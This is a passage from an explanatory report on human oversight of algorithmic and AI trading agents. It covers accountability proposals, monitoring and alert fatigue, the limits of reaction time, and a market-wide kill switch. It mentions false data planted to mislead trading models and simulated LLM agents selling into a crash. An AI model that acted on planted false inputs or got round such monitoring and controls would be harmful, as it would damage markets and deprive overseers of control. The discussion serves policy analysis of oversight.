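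But the two studies still conflict on the closing auction, and their different measures may not fully explain why. Ringgenberg and colleagues found some of the largest effects in their draft there. In a later version of their paper, *Vestigial Tails?* (2021), Hu and Murphy report that price changes in the closing auction were more likely to reverse on NYSE than on Nasdaq, and they treat the floor closure as evidence that the auction's design caused the difference.

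NYSE's own researchers also found wider spreads after the closure, but this is weaker evidence because they compared a month of falling prices with a few weeks of recovery, and because the exchange earns money from the floor. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees for the brokers' special auction orders brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018.

### Were the floor traders supervisors?

Floor brokers traded for clients and did not watch a program in order to stop it, so they were mostly not supervisors in the sense meant here. Designated market makers came closer because they could take over an auction from the software. NYSE's *Q1 2021 Options Review* (2021) says that being on the floor lets them run auctions by hand and add "human judgement" in difficult cases. While the floor was closed, they kept trading remotely but apparently could not run auctions this way.

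So the closure removed the brokers, the manual auctions and the conversations on the floor all at once. NYSE readmitted some brokers in May 2020 and market makers in mid-June. Ringgenberg and colleagues looked for the cause by studying two partial reopenings, presumably these. They concluded that people who meet in person exchange valuable information that algorithms lack. One of the researchers, Dominik Roesch, told the University at Buffalo that brokers also helped because clients could give them some latitude in how to trade.

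This is fairly good evidence that people can have information that a program lacks, but much weaker evidence for employing someone to watch a monitor. The floor traders had colleagues to talk to and used what they learned in every trade, while a supervisor may have nobody to ask and nothing to do for months. At Citigroup, the trader found the error before the staff whose job was to watch the screens did.

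### Someone to answer for each trade

A program cannot be fined or dismissed, so FMSB argues that responsibility for a bad decision cannot rest with the model alone. It wants every AI model that affects trading to have one named person who owns the code and another who is responsible for how the business uses it.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", which could be a person or a company. If the agent creates other agents and one of them sells the wrong shares, the sponsor would answer for it. The AFM presents the proposal as preparation for a possible future, since agents currently reach the market through brokers.

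A manager can be accountable for a trading system that runs under preset limits without anyone watching it trade, just as a manager is accountable for staff in another building. But naming someone who cannot see or stop the system only settles who gets the blame. FMSB seems aware of this, because it says the people responsible need alerts, information about the system's output, and both manual and automatic ways to intervene.

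Supervisors also need to be able to find out what happened. The AFM suggests that firms keep records of each model's versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions. FMSB says firms should at least confirm that a model gives the same output under the same conditions. Some language-model agents would find this test hard to pass, since the larger models in Khatchadourian's experiments often failed it.

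### Too fast for a person to stop

In 2013, Johnson and colleagues described thousands of price spikes and drops that ended before a person could have reacted. Live monitoring could not have prevented them. A person could only have set limits beforehand or dealt with the results.

The effects of a crash can outlast it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) examined crashes in single shares that took at most 1.5 seconds. Over the minute that followed, the average spread across US exchanges rose from 0.24 percent of the price to 0.58 percent, or from 12 cents to 29 on a $50 share. A trader who noticed would have been too late to prevent the damage from the crash itself, but could still have avoided trading at those spreads.

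Larger accidents have often lasted long enough for someone to step in. The table shows how much of the harm a person could still prevent, assuming the harm builds up at a steady rate. The longer examples match the durations of the main crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation (about 4 minutes), Citigroup's selling (14 minutes) and Knight's runaway trades (45 minutes).

| Length of the episode | Person acts after 10 seconds | Person acts after 2 minutes | Person acts after 10 minutes |
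|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 minutes | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 minutes | 99% | 86% | 29% |
| 45 minutes | over 99% | 96% | 78% |

Reaction time hardly matters in the longer episodes, because most of the delay comes from working out what is wrong and whether it is safe to stop trading. A firm can therefore gain more by deciding in advance when to stop than by hiring staff who react faster.

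Other problems may build up too slowly for anyone to notice. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of specialists from finance, technology and universities, discussed this in June. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), an outage at a shared AI provider could spread trouble within minutes, while similar errors at many firms could spread gradually and might become visible only when someone compared the firms. A supervisor at one firm would have plenty of time to act but might see nothing unusual.

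### Attention fades when most alarms are false

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it usually works. In a 2010 review of psychological research, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that it appears when people have other tasks to attend to. Much of this research concerns aviation and laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show how often traders miss errors, but traders on a busy desk also monitor systems that usually work while attending to other tasks.

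Ignoring alarms can look sensible when few of them are serious. Suppose a monitoring screen shows 200 alerts a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 trading days, and only five of the year's alerts are serious. A supervisor who dismisses every alert unread will be right 99.99 percent of the time. Reading each one for a minute would take three hours and 20 minutes a day.

The firm could raise the threshold so that only 1,000 alerts a year remain. If those include four of the five serious ones, one alert in 250 would be serious instead of one in 10,000, but the firm would miss the fifth. It could also plant one fake error a day among the original alerts. Staff would then see an error, real or planted, about once in 200 alerts, and the firm would learn how many they catch, but the reading would still take three hours.

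AI could add to the problem by making its output easy to accept. FMSB gives the example of a model that reads a firm's records about a client and recommends charging that client more. The trader may come to rely on the model's summary without using their own judgement. FMSB adds that traders can also rely too much on ordinary software.

### Do people panic more than programs?

A supervisor may also intervene when it would be better not to. The AFM expects that better forecasts could keep market-making programs trading in conditions where human traders would withdraw.

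Evidence from the pandemic offers some support for this. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) separates fast traders that post offers from those that accept other people's offers. More trading by those that post offers was associated with narrower spreads, and this link became stronger during the COVID-19 crisis. More trading by those that accept offers was associated with wider spreads, but that link did not change. The study also cites Chakrabarty and Pascual, who found that algorithmic traders did not pull back disproportionately during the crisis.

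But the study did not compare programs with and without human supervisors. It suggests that fast trading firms can move more money into market making during a long crisis, and people may well have made the decision to do so. The crisis also lasted for weeks, while in May 2010 many firms' programs stopped trading within minutes.

Programs can also withdraw together without anyone panicking. The AFM warns that firms with similar models may react the same way under stress, when markets behave differently from the data the models learned from. It is hard to say whether people or programs are generally steadier, and the answer probably depends on the limits people set for the programs.

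### Where the positions of 2026 differ

Statements from 2026 can seem to contradict one another. In April the AFM called for "visible human oversight" in *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), a summary of its report. In June, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic".

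Breeden's doubts were about prior approval, which the AFM did not ask for. The AFM wants people to check that models serve their intended purpose, and firms to keep their systems controllable. In its most optimistic scenario for markets ten years from now, people hardly intervene in day-to-day trading, and AI systems audit one another.

| Source | What people should do | Form of supervision |
|---|---|---|
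| FMSB, February | Own each model, watch its output and be able to intervene | Live monitoring and preset limits |
| AFM, April | Check what models are for and how they behave, and keep them controllable | Live monitoring and preset limits |
| Consortium members in the Bank of England minutes, June | Keep agents within clear limits and rehearse failures | Mainly preset limits |
| Breeden, June | Find ways to contain agents across the whole market | Preset limits, with market-wide controls still to be explored |

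Prior approval is still realistic for programs that place few orders. A person who spends 30 seconds on each order can approve 960 in an eight-hour day. A busy program can send that many in seconds, but a private customer whose agent trades five times a day would need only two and a half minutes to approve the day's orders. The customer might still not notice that a trade was based on a false headline.

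The clearest disagreement is over whether existing rules are enough. FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules. Breeden said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift, after the Bank had said for years that existing rules were sufficient. The AFM wants regulators to define who is accountable before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It also thinks the EU's market abuse rules may need reinterpreting to cover false data planted to mislead models.

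These views differ partly because they concern different markets. FMSB described wholesale trading as it stood in February. Its members would have to follow any new rules, so they have an interest in keeping the current ones. Breeden was looking further ahead, and discussed agents that shop and pay for consumers as well as agents that trade. She accepted that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

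Another disagreement is about what supervisors should watch. FMSB expects the inner workings of AI models to become harder to explain, so it puts more weight on monitoring the models' outputs. One member argued at the Consortium's February meeting that errors may become so hard to detect that firms need to monitor the separate parts of a system in real time (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

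The Consortium member's approach would be better at catching a false input. If a hoax makes a program sell 500 shares, the order looks normal, but a record of the news score might show that a single unconfirmed report made the score collapse. Watching the output works better when a program keeps repeating an order, because staff can see that it should stop without understanding why it is repeating. A firm could do both, though staff would have more alerts to read.

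In the November 2025 speech *Composing the future*, the FCA's director of market oversight said that human expertise and judgement "remain essential" (Holland, 2025). Hardly anyone in this debate disagrees. The harder question is whether to use that judgement on each order, during trading, or when setting the limits.

### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden suggested exploring a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. US share markets already halt all trading after a large fall in prices. A switch aimed at AI models could instead stop only their orders and let other trading continue.

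Whether that would help depends on what the agents are doing. The table shows two invented markets in which sellers offer 1,000 shares a minute and buyers want 700.

| Shares per minute | Agents do most of the selling | Agents do most of the buying |
|---|---|---|
| For sale before the switch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wanted before the switch | 700 | 700 |
| Agents' share of the selling | 600 | 300 |
| Agents' share of the buying | 300 | 500 |
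| For sale after the switch | 400 | 700 |
| Wanted after the switch | 400 | 200 |

The switch brings buying and selling into balance in the first market, but in the second it removes most of the buyers and makes the fall worse. The two markets have the same totals, so whoever controls the switch would need to know which orders come from agents. Both cases are plausible, because in Wang and Saxena's simulation DeepSeek agents sold into a falling market while some Gemini agents bought.

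Some members of the AI Consortium had raised a different problem in February, asking whether a kill switch could disrupt functions that others need. Their example was a switch that shuts off a system but also impedes payments across the financial system. Something similar could happen in trading. Suppose a dealer's program has bought $10 million of shares and is selling futures to offset the risk. If the switch stops the program after it has sold $4 million of futures, the dealer is left exposed to a fall in the price of the other $6 million of shares, perhaps in the middle of a crash.

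A narrower switch might let programs finish trades that reduce their risk. But some of those trades would be sales, and the software would have to determine which ones to allow. The members also warned that agents may act too quickly for people to escalate problems through the usual chain. A switch that needs several people's approval could be activated too late, while an automatic one could trigger on bad data, as earlier safeguards have.

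*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests restricting AI agents by cutting off their access to payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT, if they depend on them. This could work for an agent that shops online. It would take longer to affect one that trades with money already in a brokerage account, because that agent can keep buying and selling without making a new payment.

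Members at the June meeting suggested wargames, in which firms act out a failure, as an alternative where human approval is impractical. A wargame could also test a kill switch before a crisis. Several firms could stop their agents at the same moment in a simulated market and see which payments fail, which trades are left half finished and how many buyers remain.
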